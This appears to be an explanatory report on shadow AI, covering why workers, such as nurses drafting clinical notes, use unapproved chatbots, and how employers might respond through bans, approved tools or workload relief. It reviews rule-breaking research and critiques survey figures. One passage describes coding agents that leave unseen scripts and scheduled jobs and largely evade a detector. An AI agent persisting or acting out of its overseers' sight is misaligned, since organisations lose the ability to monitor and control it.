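# Workload pressure and the use of unapproved AI tools at work

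## What unsanctioned AI delegation is

Unsanctioned AI delegation is handing all or part of a work task to an AI tool that the employer has forbidden or never approved. The worker stays responsible for the result. For example, a mental health nurse might reach the end of a shift with six patient notes still to write. She pastes her jottings into her personal ChatGPT account, skims the output, and copies it into the record.

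A senior manager at Health New Zealand, the country's public health service, wrote to all mental health and addiction staff in the Rotorua Lakes district, warning that anyone who used free tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for clinical notes would face disciplinary action. The Public Service Association, the country's largest trade union, blamed workload for the use of these tools. In its *Threats Won’t Fix Health NZ’s AI Problem, Investment Will*, national secretary Fleur Fitzsimons said health workers were "under enormous pressure and looking for ways to manage their workloads" and needed training and approved tools instead of threats. She gave no figures, and a union has its own reasons to point at staffing, but she may well be right. Checking her explanation first requires separating the different things that "using unapproved AI" covers.

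### Shadow IT and shadow AI

Long before chatbots, workers were using software, devices and online services for work without approval. Security specialists call this technology shadow IT. In *Shadow IT* (2023), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises organisations on digital security, gives some fairly innocent examples, such as a personal cloud folder for reaching a file from home or a smart doorbell on the office network. The agency attributes most shadow IT to people who cannot finish a task with the tools they have. It advises security teams not to blame them, because colleagues who see someone punished will keep quiet about their own shortcuts.

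Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the organisation's approval or oversight. Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, calls it the successor to shadow IT but distinguishes the two. An unapproved file-sharing service stores a document and returns it unchanged, whereas a chatbot writes the document or draws the conclusion in it, often with no record of how.

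Definitions of the older term differ. The NCSC uses it for assets that the organisation does not know about, while *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) quotes an earlier definition based on formal approval by the IT department. The two definitions often give different results in practice. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with senior staff at 27 Australian organisations that run energy, water and communications services. Some of those managers knew that people were using public chatbots, and one expected to block the chatbots only after supplying a corporate replacement. Approval is the better test, because a manager can tolerate a tool without negotiating a contract or assessing any risk.

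Unsanctioned use is a slightly wider term than shadow AI because it includes unapproved uses of approved tools. One Australian interviewee described staff combining approved technology with data they had permission to see, in ways that nobody had assessed. Software suppliers add to the confusion by switching on new AI features in products that the organisation bought years ago. Sherwood reported in *Corrections labels staff's AI use as 'unacceptable'* that New Zealand's prison and probation service limits staff to Microsoft Copilot and blocks other public AI applications on its network. Some staff had nonetheless used AI to draft formal reports, including reports on extended supervision orders, which govern how closely the state monitors certain offenders in the community. Such use would be unapproved even with Copilot.

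### Forbidden, unmentioned, or alongside an approved tool

After the Rotorua memo, a nurse who pastes notes into ChatGPT is breaking an explicit rule. Even then, the rule may depend on the task and the data as well as the tool. Health New Zealand's *Generative AI and Large Language Models* forbids staff to enter personal or confidential information into unapproved tools, or to use generative AI for clinical decisions. For other work it tolerates such tools if staff check the output and acknowledge the help. So a nurse may be allowed to use a chatbot for a ward newsletter but face discipline for using the same one for a patient note.

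Other workplaces have a policy vacuum, meaning that no written rule allows or forbids AI use. Workers there have to guess whether they can use it, and they may reasonably guess yes. Several of the Australian interviewees said they took executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment before anybody had written a policy. By the time their employers wrote one, they were already in the habit of using AI.

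Some people use their own AI tools alongside an approved one. Many of the Australian organisations supplied Copilot, but staff also kept using ChatGPT. They already had an AI tool, so the reason may be habit or a belief that the public tool is better.

The distinction matters when reading percentages. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. Those people could be in any of the three situations. They also cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. That figure excludes workers whose employer has no policy and includes workers who misused an approved tool. Butler reports that 34% of professionals, and about 27% of those in government, use AI tools that their organisation has not sanctioned, which covers both forbidden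 tools and tools the organisation has not mentioned. The three studies' percentages are not directly comparable because the researchers asked different people different questions.

### Consumer and enterprise accounts

A consumer account is a free or paid account that a person opens for themselves under the provider's standard terms. Health New Zealand classes both kinds as public access, so a nurse who pays for her own subscription is still using a public-access tool. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports a September 2026 warning from the NCSC that a consumer service may store what people type, or use it to improve the service, unless specific privacy controls are in place. The employer normally has no agreement with the provider and no way to see what people entered.

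An enterprise account is one that an organisation buys under a contract covering what the provider may do with the data and how it must protect them. The software can be nearly identical to the free version. Health New Zealand endorses the enterprise version of Heidi, an AI scribe (a tool that turns a recorded consultation into a draft note), but not the free one. An official told eHealthNews.nz that free versions lack the same contractual guarantees and security standards. The health minister has announced that every emergency department in the country now has an AI scribe, according to RNZ's *AI scribe tool being used in emergency departments*. Clinicians who draft notes with unapproved AI tools still risk a disciplinary hearing, even though the minister encourages others in the same health service to use AI for this task.

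Asking workers whether they use "approved tools" can also miss unsanctioned use, because some use free versions of the tools their company has approved. Data Centre Solutions' *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* reports that around 34% of respondents to a survey by the security firm BlackFog said they did this. These workers could truthfully name the approved product and still send company data to its provider under consumer terms every day.

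### Disclosure risk and unchecked-output risk

Disclosure risk is the risk that confidential data reaches an outside company through the tool. In 2023, Samsung discovered that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, and it then banned generative AI tools for its staff. In a case like that, the harm occurs when the data is uploaded, regardless of how good the chatbot's answer is.

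Unchecked-output risk is the risk that an AI error gets into the work because nobody checked for it. Suppose the nurse's notes mention a drug that the patient stopped taking in March, and the chatbot's paragraph lists it as current. If she misses the mistake, the next doctor will read it as fact. The error would be just as dangerous if the text had never left the hospital's own computers.

Reducing the confidentiality risk can leave the accuracy risk unchanged, and vice versa. An enterprise contract restricts what the provider may do with the patient's details, but it does not affect whether the drug list is right. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026), one physician described entering a de-identified history and test results into ChatGPT, which suggested possible diagnoses. Removing names protects the patient's identity fairly well, but the suggestions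 can still be wrong. Conversely, an engineer can check every line of a chatbot's code and still have disclosed the source code.

The output is also hard to check. Health New Zealand warns that these tools produce made-up information and sources that look credible, and that the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Asking the chatbot again therefore doesn't verify its first answer. Somebody has to go back to the patient or the file, which takes up the time the worker was trying to save.

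### From drafting to acting

In all these examples a person pastes text in and copies text out, but delegation now extends to agents. Canale and Soulis describe an agent as software in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, has a tool carry it out, and uses the result to choose the next action. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex work this way on an employee's laptop, with the employee's own access rights. They can run commands, edit files, install software and contact outside services. They can also leave behind scripts and scheduled jobs that the IT department does not know about.

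Both risks are greater with an agent than with a chatbot. A worker using a chatbot chooses which text to paste, whereas an agent with access to a folder can read everything in it. A worker can catch a mistake in a chatbot's draft before using it, but an agent may have already changed a file by mistake. The NCSC also warned that an attacker who exploits a flaw in an agent could gain the data, services and privileges it holds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

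It is unclear how many workers run agents without approval. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed executives and managers between December 2025 and April 2026, and none reported unapproved agents. "It's just chat", one said. But executives and managers can report only what they hear about. Canale and Soulis built a detector for agents on Windows computers, and in their tests a scan caught an intermittently running agent only about a third of the time. They also cite a vendor's count from nearly 10,000 software developers' machines. About half of the developers had installed at least one server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools, and some of those servers were missing from the employer's central inventory. Developers are probably well ahead of water utilities in using such tools, and a connected tool does not prove that someone is running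 an unapproved agent. Still, the fact that a manager hasn't seen any agents is weak evidence that there are none.

### Workload pressure and its rivals

Workload pressure means having more work than fits in the time available. Researchers can measure it by hours, caseload or deadlines, or by asking people whether they can keep up. Time pressure is a narrower term for a limit on the time for one task, which an experimenter can impose in a laboratory. A lawyer with a filing due at five o'clock is under time pressure even if the rest of the month is quiet.

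Neither is the same as liking to save time, but much of the evidence doesn't separate them. People with a light week enjoy finishing early too. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues treat productivity pressures and efficiency gains as a single driver of shadow AI, although one is a burden and the other is a benefit. In the BlackFog survey, 60% of respondents would accept security risks "to improve efficiency or meet deadlines", which doesn't distinguish people under deadline pressure from those who just want to work more efficiently.

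People also use unapproved AI tools for reasons other than workload. One is convenience. As an Australian interviewee put it, "Everybody has Gemini on their phone". Another is curiosity, and a few of the Swedish physicians had programmed their own tools to see what AI could do. Some people feel pressure from managers to use AI, which often coincides with a heavy workload but is a separate motive. Others lack a working alternative. One Australian organisation still had databases from the 1980s, and NCSC New Zealand's *Managing unsanctioned IT* attributes much shadow IT to approval processes that take too long.

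If workload is the main cause, unapproved use should rise when caseloads rise and fall when extra staff arrive, even if access to phones stays the same. If convenience is the main cause, extra staff should make little difference, but a more convenient approved tool should reduce unapproved use a lot. The two causes can also combine, with pressure giving people a reason to bend a rule and phones giving them the means. In that case, removing either one might be enough to prevent unapproved use.

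### Three responses

Employers can respond in three broad ways, which they can combine. Each can be worthwhile even if some unapproved AI use continues. The NCSC advises organisations to reduce shadow AI without expecting to eliminate it. David Chismon, its technology chief for architecture, explained that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools".

A ban is a written prohibition, a technical block, or both. The Rotorua memo was a written prohibition, while the prison service had both a rule and a block. The natural measure of a ban's success is whether unapproved use falls across all devices. Several Australian managers feared that a block would push people onto personal phones, where nobody could see their use. An employer who counts only traffic on the office network would mistake that shift for a drop in use.

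Employers supply approved AI tools to displace unapproved ones. If this works, the amount of confidential data going to companies that have no contract with the employer should drop. Total AI use may well rise, which would not in itself be a failure. Displacement would not necessarily reduce errors. Approved tools also make mistakes, and staff might check their output less carefully because the employer has approved them.

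Workload relief is a change that cuts the work or adds time or staff, with or without AI. If Fitzsimons is right, it should reduce unapproved use, because fewer people would need the shortcut. It should also reduce unchecked errors, since a nurse with twenty spare minutes can read the paragraph properly. It might not increase disclosure much if she keeps using her home account out of habit.

An approved AI scribe could also count as relief if the time it saves goes back to the clinician, though that isn't guaranteed. According to RNZ, the health minister's main claim for the scribes was that a doctor using one sees an average of one more patient per shift. That is good for patients, but it also gives the doctor another note to write.

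## Why people under pressure break workplace rules

Much of what researchers know about why staff break rules on technology comes from studies of office computer security and hospital drug rounds, most of which predate ChatGPT. In these studies, employers had introduced procedures to prevent rare but serious harms. The procedures took time, and many staff found quicker ways to do their work.

### The compliance budget

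Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the personal drawbacks and benefits of complying, along with what they thought it did for the company. The researchers compared employees' willingness to comply to a financial budget. People will give only limited time and effort to security, and a fiddly password system can use these up, leaving little for the next rule, even a sensible one.

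*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) drew on 126 interviews at an energy company and a survey of 1,256 employees. In one survey scenario, a group had to share a large set of files before a deadline, but some members lacked permission to open them, and getting permission would take about a week. The most popular option, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to the whole group. The people who chose it knew it was a serious breach, rating it four out of five for severity. In their comments, most respondents described the harm from missing the deadline as definite and severe, and the harm from the breach as only possible. Every option broke the rules, though, so the survey can't show how many people would have waited the week.

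*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews, apparently from the same round at the same company. Forty-seven people said that following the security rules slowed down their work, and 38 blamed slow IT support. One interviewee described a new colleague who borrowed other people's logins for about four months because his own access came through only when he was about to leave. Even so, 108 of the 118 said they took active steps to protect information, and many built some security into their workarounds. One copied files to an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker, then deleted them afterwards, which is a fairly weak precaution because anyone who finds the stick can often recover deleted files.

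The interviews are good evidence that slow procedures lead people to break rules, but weaker evidence about the effect of workload. Slow procedures are annoying in quiet weeks too, and neither analysis compared busy staff with less busy ones.

### Stressful rules and stressful days

Security rules can themselves create pressure. D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss (2014), in *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, surveyed 539 employees and found that burdensome, complex or ambiguous requirements were associated with stress. Stressed employees tended to cope through moral disengagement, persuading themselves that a rule didn't really bind them because, for example, "everyone does it" or "nobody could work like this". Disengaged employees were more likely to break the rules. D'Arcy, Herath and colleagues (2018), in *Employee Moral Disengagement in Response to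 Stressful Information Security Requirements*, repeated the test with different respondents and found the same pattern, but called for more rigorous designs. A person who has already decided to ignore a rule may describe it as burdensome, and it is hard to tell from a survey which came first.

In a diary study, *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, Posey and Shoss (2022) asked more than 330 people working remotely during the pandemic to report their stress and rule-breaking over ten workdays. Of these, 67% broke a security rule at least once, and on average people failed to comply on about one task in 20. They were substantially more likely to break rules knowingly on days when they felt more stressed.

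Posey and Shoss also asked people why they had knowingly broken a rule. Three answers accounted for 85% of cases: to do their own job better, to get something they needed, and to help others get work done. People wanted to cause harm in only 3% of cases. The 85% figure may make respondents look slightly better than they should, because "to get something I needed" could cover a good deal besides work. People also can't report breaches they didn't notice.

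The study is weaker evidence about workload than it may appear. The common sources of stress that Posey and Shoss list are family demands, fear of losing one's job, and the security rules themselves, not a heavy workload. Repeated computer failures on a given day could also cause both the stress and the rule-breaking.

### Barcodes and patients per nurse

Hospital research comes closer to measuring workload pressure. Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcode on a drug and then the one on the patient's wristband, and a computer raises an alarm if either doesn't match the prescription. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied this procedure at five American hospitals by watching nurses, interviewing staff, attending meetings and reading the system's logs (*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, 2008).

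One study of barcode scanning in hospitals identified 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs, computer carts or belt rings, so they could scan the copies without walking to the bed. The computer then recorded a correct scan, although nobody had checked that the right person was getting the drug. An unread AI draft in a patient's record has much the same defect, because it makes a step the nurse skipped look completed.

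Koppel and colleagues found 31 probable causes of the 15 workarounds, including inadequate staffing. Slow or difficult scanning contributed to 14 of them. In a month of logs from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of drugs, and the reasons they entered were mostly technical. For about 24,600 of roughly 31,800 overrides, they reported that the barcode wouldn't scan. Some barcodes were unreadable because a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered them. Staffing came up only in interviews and in a formal risk analysis. Nurses may prefer to blame the scanner in an official log, but a scanner that doesn't work is also a good reason to bypass it.

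van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, measured caseload directly. Trained observers followed 272 nurses at four Dutch hospitals and recorded 5,793 occasions on which a nurse gave a drug. The nurses knew that someone was watching them but not exactly what the observer was recording. They used a workaround 63% of the time. On shifts with six or more patients per nurse the figure was 85%, compared with 45% on shifts with five or fewer. After adjustment for the ward type, the day, the time and the kind of drug, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times higher on the more crowded shifts, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 10.8. Workarounds were also more common in the evening than in the morning, and on Mondays than on Sundays.

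This is probably the best evidence from before chatbots that a heavier caseload goes with more rule-breaking. A serious weakness is that the four hospitals had different average caseloads (four, five, six and seven patients per nurse) and also used different software. The analysis allowed for differences between wards and between nurses but not between hospitals, so some of the apparent effect of caseload could be due to worse software or a laxer hospital. The number of drugs per patient, another measure of workload, made no difference.

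Besides skipping steps, hospital staff have brought in their own tools. *The Paradoxes of Digital Tools in Hospitals* (Wosny, Strasser and Hastings, 2024) found that 12 of 52 doctors and nurses interviewed in Switzerland reported unauthorised technology such as private devices and messaging apps, often to share information quickly. The paper attributes this to official systems that malfunctioned, were hard to use or didn't work together. This suggests that the lack of working official tools contributed at least as much as workload.

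### Breaking a rule to help the employer

Some of this rule-breaking is meant to help others. Psychologists use the term unethical pro-organizational behavior for acts intended to help an employer or its members that violate wider standards of conduct, such as the law or ordinary honesty. A standard example is a salesperson who hides a product's defect to protect the company's revenue. The person may gain nothing directly and may even feel loyal. *Effects of Task Type and Organization Identification on Shadow AI Usage* (Huang, 2026) describes a planned experiment that applies the idea to shadow AI.

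The term only partly fits the older studies. In the diary study, people said about 18% of their violations were meant to help a coworker, a clearly pro-organizational aim. Some nurses in the barcode study muted the scanner's alarms because they thought the noise would disturb patients. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) connects nurses' workarounds with the wish to be a "good nurse". It is debatable whether any of this is unethical. Muting an alarm breaks a procedure for a patient's sake, but it also makes a dangerous mistake easier to miss.

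Motives are also mixed. A nurse who finishes her notes with ChatGPT gives the hospital a complete record and gets home on time, and she probably couldn't say how much each reason counted. The distinction between helping the employer and helping oneself still matters, because telling staff that unapproved AI is disloyal may have little effect on people who think they are helping their employer, particularly if their managers agree. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse found that some managers considered password sharing acceptable because they cared more about getting the work done.

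### An illustrative model

A small calculation brings these ideas together. It is only an illustration, and every figure in it is invented. Suppose that a worker uses an unapproved AI tool when

**hours saved × value of an hour > chance of getting caught × penalty + effort and guilt**

The value of an hour to a worker is what she would give up for an extra hour that week, which can be very different from her hourly pay. An extra hour might mean a longer tea break in a quiet week, but in an overloaded week it might let her get home for dinner instead of working unpaid until nine.

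Suppose a nurse can save two hours a week on notes by drafting them with a personal chatbot account and then checking the drafts. She thinks there is a 1% chance in any week that the hospital will catch her, and that a disciplinary hearing would be as bad as losing $5,000, so the expected penalty is $50. Effort and guilt add another $30, for a total cost of $80. In a week when an hour is worth $20 to her, the two hours are worth $40 and she writes the notes herself. In a week when an hour is worth $60, they are worth $120 and she uses the chatbot. She switches at $40 an hour, even though the tool, the rule and her character stay the same.

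Pressure also affects whether she checks the output. Suppose checking takes half an hour, so skipping it raises her saving from two hours to two and a half. If there is a 1% chance that an unchecked error gets her into trouble worth $2,500, skipping the check has an expected cost of $25. Checking is then worthwhile to her only while an hour of her time is worth less than $50.

| Week | Value of an hour | Use the tool and check | Use the tool, skip the check | Her choice |
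|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | $20 | −$40 | −$55 | Write the notes herself |
| Busy | $45 | +$10 | +$7.50 | Use the tool and check |
| Overloaded | $60 | +$40 | +$45 | Use the tool, skip the check |

The result for the busy week in the middle depends on the figures. If an unchecked error cost her $15 instead of $25, checking would stop being worthwhile at $30 an hour, and she would skip the check whenever she was busy enough to use the tool.

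The $25 is also only the cost to her. A wrong drug in the record could do a patient far more harm, and most of the harm from a leak would fall on patients and the hospital. She weighs those harms only as far as she cares about them or expects blame. So her choice can be reasonable for her even if the hospital would never make it on her behalf.

### Where the three responses enter

A ban works mainly through the expected penalty. If the hospital doubles the penalty, the nurse's total cost rises from $80 to $130, and she stops using the chatbot even at $60 an hour. She starts again at about $62, well above the rate at which she stops checking. In this example, the ban prevents all careful use, but the most overloaded people still use the chatbot without checking.

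A penalty deters the nurse only if she believes the hospital might catch her. If she puts the chance at one in a thousand, the expected penalty from a $5,000 fine is $5, and doubling the fine adds only another $5. *Behaviour and compliance in organisations*, a paper from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes regulators as tending to combine detection with punishment, but a threatening memo threatens only the punishment. A researcher who co-wrote *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* had studied a company that threatened instant dismissal for breaking any of its main security rules. Carrying out the threat would have meant sacking half the workforce every month. A technical block can work without any threat, because the nurse then has to type the notes into her own phone, which uses up some of the time she hoped to save.

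An approved tool gives her another option, with no penalty and presumably no guilt. Suppose it is a little worse than her chatbot and saves two hours before checking instead of two and a half. At $60 an hour, she gains $95 from the approved tool and $45 from the chatbot, so she switches. But if the approved tool saved less than about an hour and ten minutes before checking, she would keep using the chatbot despite the risk of a hearing. Buying and announcing an approved tool may therefore not be enough to make her switch.

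With the approved tool, she still skips the check above $50 an hour, and she now uses AI in quiet weeks too. If she also assumes that the hospital will share the blame for errors made by software it chose, the cost to her of an unchecked error might fall from $25 to $10. She would then skip the check above $20 an hour, so she would check only in quiet weeks.

Reducing the nurse's workload lowers the value of an hour of her time. If extra staff bring it down from $60 to $45, she keeps using the chatbot but starts checking its output again. She stops using it only if the value falls below $40. An employer who judged the extra staff by the number of people using unapproved tools would see no change, even though fewer mistakes were getting into the notes.

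### Habit, curiosity and colleagues

People don't do this arithmetic, and the terms in the formula aren't fully independent. If D'Arcy and colleagues are right about moral disengagement, stress reduces guilt as well as making each hour more valuable, so pressure would matter more than the example suggests. The model also treats every skipped check as a decision, but some result from automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's suggestion instead of checking it. This can happen even when they have plenty of time.

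A formula based on saving hours leaves out curiosity, which led the Swedish physicians to program their own AI tools to see what they could do. A quiet week might give people like them more time to experiment, so reducing workloads could increase unapproved use.

Colleagues teach each other workarounds, which makes rules easier to break, and their example makes breaking them feel normal. In the 118 interviews, one employee said that "the first trick that was taught to me" for files blocked by the company's filters was to ask the sender to change the file type. Binghamton University's *Some employees more likely to adhere to information security policies than others* reports research in which subcultures within an organisation influenced whether employees broke security rules. Two equally overloaded wards could therefore behave quite differently if a nurse on one of them shows everybody a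 workaround.

Leaving out habit causes the most difficulty for anyone planning a response. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse summed up their interviewees' attitude as "we've done it many times and nothing bad happened". Each week without an incident makes the risk look smaller and the tool easier to use. Someone who starts using it during a busy winter may then find it worthwhile at $25 an hour, and keep using it through a quiet summer after the extra staff arrive.

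## Surveys of whole workforces and tests of what predicts unsanctioned use

Estimates of how many workers use unapproved AI tools range from about one in five to four in five. Much of that range comes from differences in who answered and what they were asked. The surveys are also poor evidence on whether workload causes this use, because hardly any measured how much work people had.

### The surveys and their sponsors

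Most of the sponsors sell something that a worried employer might buy. Microsoft sells Copilot, and in its *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* the head of its UK business concludes that "only enterprise-grade AI" gives employees what they want. *Shadow AI Threat Grows Inside Enterprises* comes from BlackFog, a security firm whose software stops data leaving company devices. Lenovo, whose survey appears in HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, sells computers and IT services.

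Two newer surveys date from spring 2026. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures, sponsored *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). TrustedTech, which resells Microsoft products, sponsored *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security*, and its advice to employers includes setting up Copilot properly.

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, is probably the most careful of these surveys. KPMG sells consulting, but academics worked on the study and published the question, the answer scale and their method for removing careless respondents. The other sponsors hired outside polling firms, which offers some protection, but their announcements mostly paraphrase the questions. High figures are good for these sponsors' business but aren't necessarily wrong.

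| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees, October 2025 | Have ever used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
| Microsoft | The same people | Use them every week | 51% |
| BlackFog | 2,000 employees of UK and US companies with over 500 staff, November 2025 | Use AI tools the employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
| HCAMag, on Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees of organisations with at least 1,000 workers, 12 countries, December 2025 and January 2026 | Use AI outside the oversight of the IT department | One-fifth to one-third |
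| TrustedTech | 2,001 UK and US employees, March 2026 | Use unapproved AI tools | 48% |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, four countries, April 2026 | AI users who have used a tool they believed company policy forbade | 66% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | 32,352 people in work, 47 countries | AI users who have broken a policy or guideline on AI, even if rarely | 44% |

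### How the wording changes the figure

Estimates of unapproved use depend heavily on the time frame. In Microsoft's survey, 71% had used an unapproved tool at some point, but only 51% did so every week. The other 20% could include people who used one only once. In BlackFog's survey a month later, 49% said they used unsanctioned tools, which is close to Microsoft's weekly figure.

It also matters whether a question covers forbidden tools or merely unapproved ones. PagerDuty counted only people who believed that company policy didn't allow the tool. Although this is narrower than shadow AI, PagerDuty's figure of 66% is higher than most of the other surveys found, probably partly because it covers only people who had used AI for work, all of them office staff at large companies. PagerDuty also reports that 48% of these rule-breakers faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary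 action. If both figures are right, about three in ten office workers who use AI at these companies have faced formal consequences for it, which is hard to believe.

The Melbourne figure for breaking a policy, 44%, covers only workers who use AI, though people often quote it as a share of all 48,000 respondents. Only the 32,352 respondents who were in work answered the workplace questions, and 27% of them said they never intentionally used AI at work. Including that 27% lowers the share who have broken a policy to about 32%. The 44% includes 13 percentage points who said they did so "rarely". Some of the workers were self-employed (16%) or owned a business (7%), and it is not obvious whose policy they would be breaking.

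It is also unclear which policies people had in mind. Only 34% of the Melbourne workers said their organisation had guidance on generative AI, while 6% said it had a ban, 41% said it had no policy and 19% didn't know. Some of the 44% who admitted breaking "policies or guidelines" may have been thinking of older confidentiality rules. The 44% also includes people who misused approved tools, so it doesn't measure how many used unapproved ones.

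Lenovo's figure is vaguer still, describing up to a third of employees as operating "beyond IT oversight". Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* puts between a fifth and a third outside the IT function's "influence and governance". One question put to one sample normally gives a single percentage, so the range may combine several. Lenovo also found that 22% of AI users had no AI tools from their employer and 31% had no training. These figures fall near the two ends of the range, but neither measures unsanctioned use. For example, a worker whose employer supplies no AI tools may have her manager's permission to use a public chatbot.

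Surveys get higher figures when they ask people about their colleagues' inappropriate AI use than when they ask about their own. In the Melbourne survey, 47% of AI users said they had used AI at work in ways that could be considered inappropriate, but 63% had seen or heard of other people doing so. Some people surely hide their own behaviour, even in an anonymous survey. However, one indiscreet person in a team of ten can give the other nine something to report, so the 63% figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

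Similar confusion arises when researchers count companies instead of people. Fortune (2025) reported that a study by MIT's Project NANDA found workers using personal chatbot accounts at more than 90% of companies. A company with only one such worker would count towards that figure, so the share of workers doing this could still be small. One of the higher estimates for individuals comes from UpGuard, also a security company. CIO Influence's *New Research from UpGuard* puts unauthorised use at eight in ten employees.

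Wording can even produce contradictions within one questionnaire. Carter (2026), in *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, asked 1,136 American nurses whether they had used generative AI for any work task in the past 12 months, and about 65% said yes. A separate question asked how often they used it for clinical tasks. These should be a subset of work tasks, yet 74% reported at least some use. Forty nurses said they hadn't used AI for work all year but used it for clinical tasks every week or every day. Carter attributes this to the second question having no time limit. That could explain the answers of a nurse who last used AI two years ago, but it is a poor explanation for those of a daily user, and carelessness seems at least as likely.

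### Stated reasons and overload

Several surveys asked people why they used unapproved tools, and heavy workloads did not stand out among the answers. In Microsoft's survey, 41% said they were used to the tools from their personal lives, and 28% said their company provided no approved option. The senior decision-makers TrustedTech surveyed most often mentioned limited access to approved tools (29%) and finding the unapproved ones more efficient (28%). However, these surveys probably offered a fixed list of answers, so respondents may not have been able to choose workload as a reason.

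BlackFog's survey comes closest to asking about pressure. Its headline says 60% of employees "would take risks to meet deadlines", but the statement they agreed with also mentioned working faster, so the figure doesn't single out people with deadlines. It also measures opinion rather than use. Only 49% of the same sample said they used unsanctioned tools, so some of those who thought the risk worthwhile presumably weren't taking it.

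Even an answer such as "to save time" would not establish overload, because people with a light workload like to save time too. Microsoft also asked how people would use the time that AI assistants, approved or not, saved them. The top answers were a better work-life balance (37%), developing new skills at work (31%) and focusing on more meaningful work (28%). Overworked people might well want a better work-life balance, but so might anyone else, and people with far too much work don't usually ask for time to learn new skills.

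People can also be wrong about their own motives, or report the most respectable one. "I was trying to hit the deadline" sounds better to an employer than "I couldn't be bothered to write it myself". D'Arcy and colleagues found similar self-justification among people who broke security rules.

Even if everyone answers honestly, researchers need to survey non-users as well as users to find out whether workload affects the use of unapproved tools. Imagine a company with 1,000 employees, of whom 600 are overloaded and 300 use an unapproved chatbot. If overload had no effect on chatbot use, about 180 of the 300 users and 420 of the 700 non-users would be overloaded, which is 60% of each group. A survey of users alone could report that 60% of them had too much work, and readers would probably take that as evidence that overwork drives shadow AI.

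### Studies that measure predictors

A better test is to measure workload separately from AI use, among both users and non-users, and see whether the two rise together. Very few studies of AI at work have done this.

Researchers in the 2025 Melbourne study found a correlation of 0.31 between how much strain employees felt at work and how complacently they used AI. Complacent use includes relying on AI output without evaluating it, which 66% of AI users admitted doing at least rarely. The correlation is moderate by the standards of survey research, but the two measures share about 10% of their variation (the square of the correlation), which leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

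The result is also only loosely about workload pressure and unapproved tools. People can feel strain because of a bullying manager or an insecure job. The researchers connected the strain with pressure to use AI, since 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't. People can also be complacent with a tool their employer bought, so the result has more to do with the risk of unchecked output than with shadow AI. AI might also be causing the strain. Among employees whose organisations used AI, 26% said it had increased their workload, although 40% said it had reduced it. The researchers warn against inferring cause from any of these correlations, because respondents answered all the questions at the same time.

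One study has measured overload directly, but for shadow IT in general rather than AI tools. *Understanding Shadow IT usage* draws on a survey of 345 "IT-inclined" employees in Nigeria. It used a statistical model to relate their use of unapproved technology to work overload, access to official IT and employee strain, and concluded that systems which reduce overload would also reduce shadow IT. This supports the workload explanation and adds evidence from outside the rich countries that dominate the literature. But IT-inclined employees aren't typical, and overload could lead people to use an unapproved file-sharing service but not a chatbot, or the reverse.

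Carter's nursing study has a much stronger method, and it illustrates what researchers have chosen to measure instead. It used logistic regression to estimate how each factor relates to the odds that a nurse had used generative AI for work in the past year, holding the other measured factors constant. The results are odds ratios, where a value above 1 means higher odds of use and a value below 1 means lower odds.

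| Factor | Odds ratio for any use at work | Odds ratio for more frequent clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra point of supervisor support (five-point scale) | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| Each extra point of organisational support (five-point scale) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Unsure whether a workplace AI policy exists, compared with having none | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Has a workplace AI policy, compared with having none | 0.72 (not significant) | 0.97 (not significant) |
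| Untrained and not interested in training, compared with trained | 0.16 | 0.24 |

For a nurse with an even chance of using AI, the model's predicted chance would be about 59% if her supervisor were one point more supportive and nothing else were different. It would be about 38% if she were unsure about the policy instead of knowing that there was none. Nurses in doubt seem to hold back, whereas the Australian interviewees took their executives' enthusiasm as permission.

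Before Carter adjusted for the other factors, nurses whose workplace had an AI policy had nearly twice the odds of using AI as those whose workplace had none. After adjustment, there was no clear difference. The likely reason is that hospitals that write AI policies also train and encourage their staff, and training and encouragement are associated with greater use.

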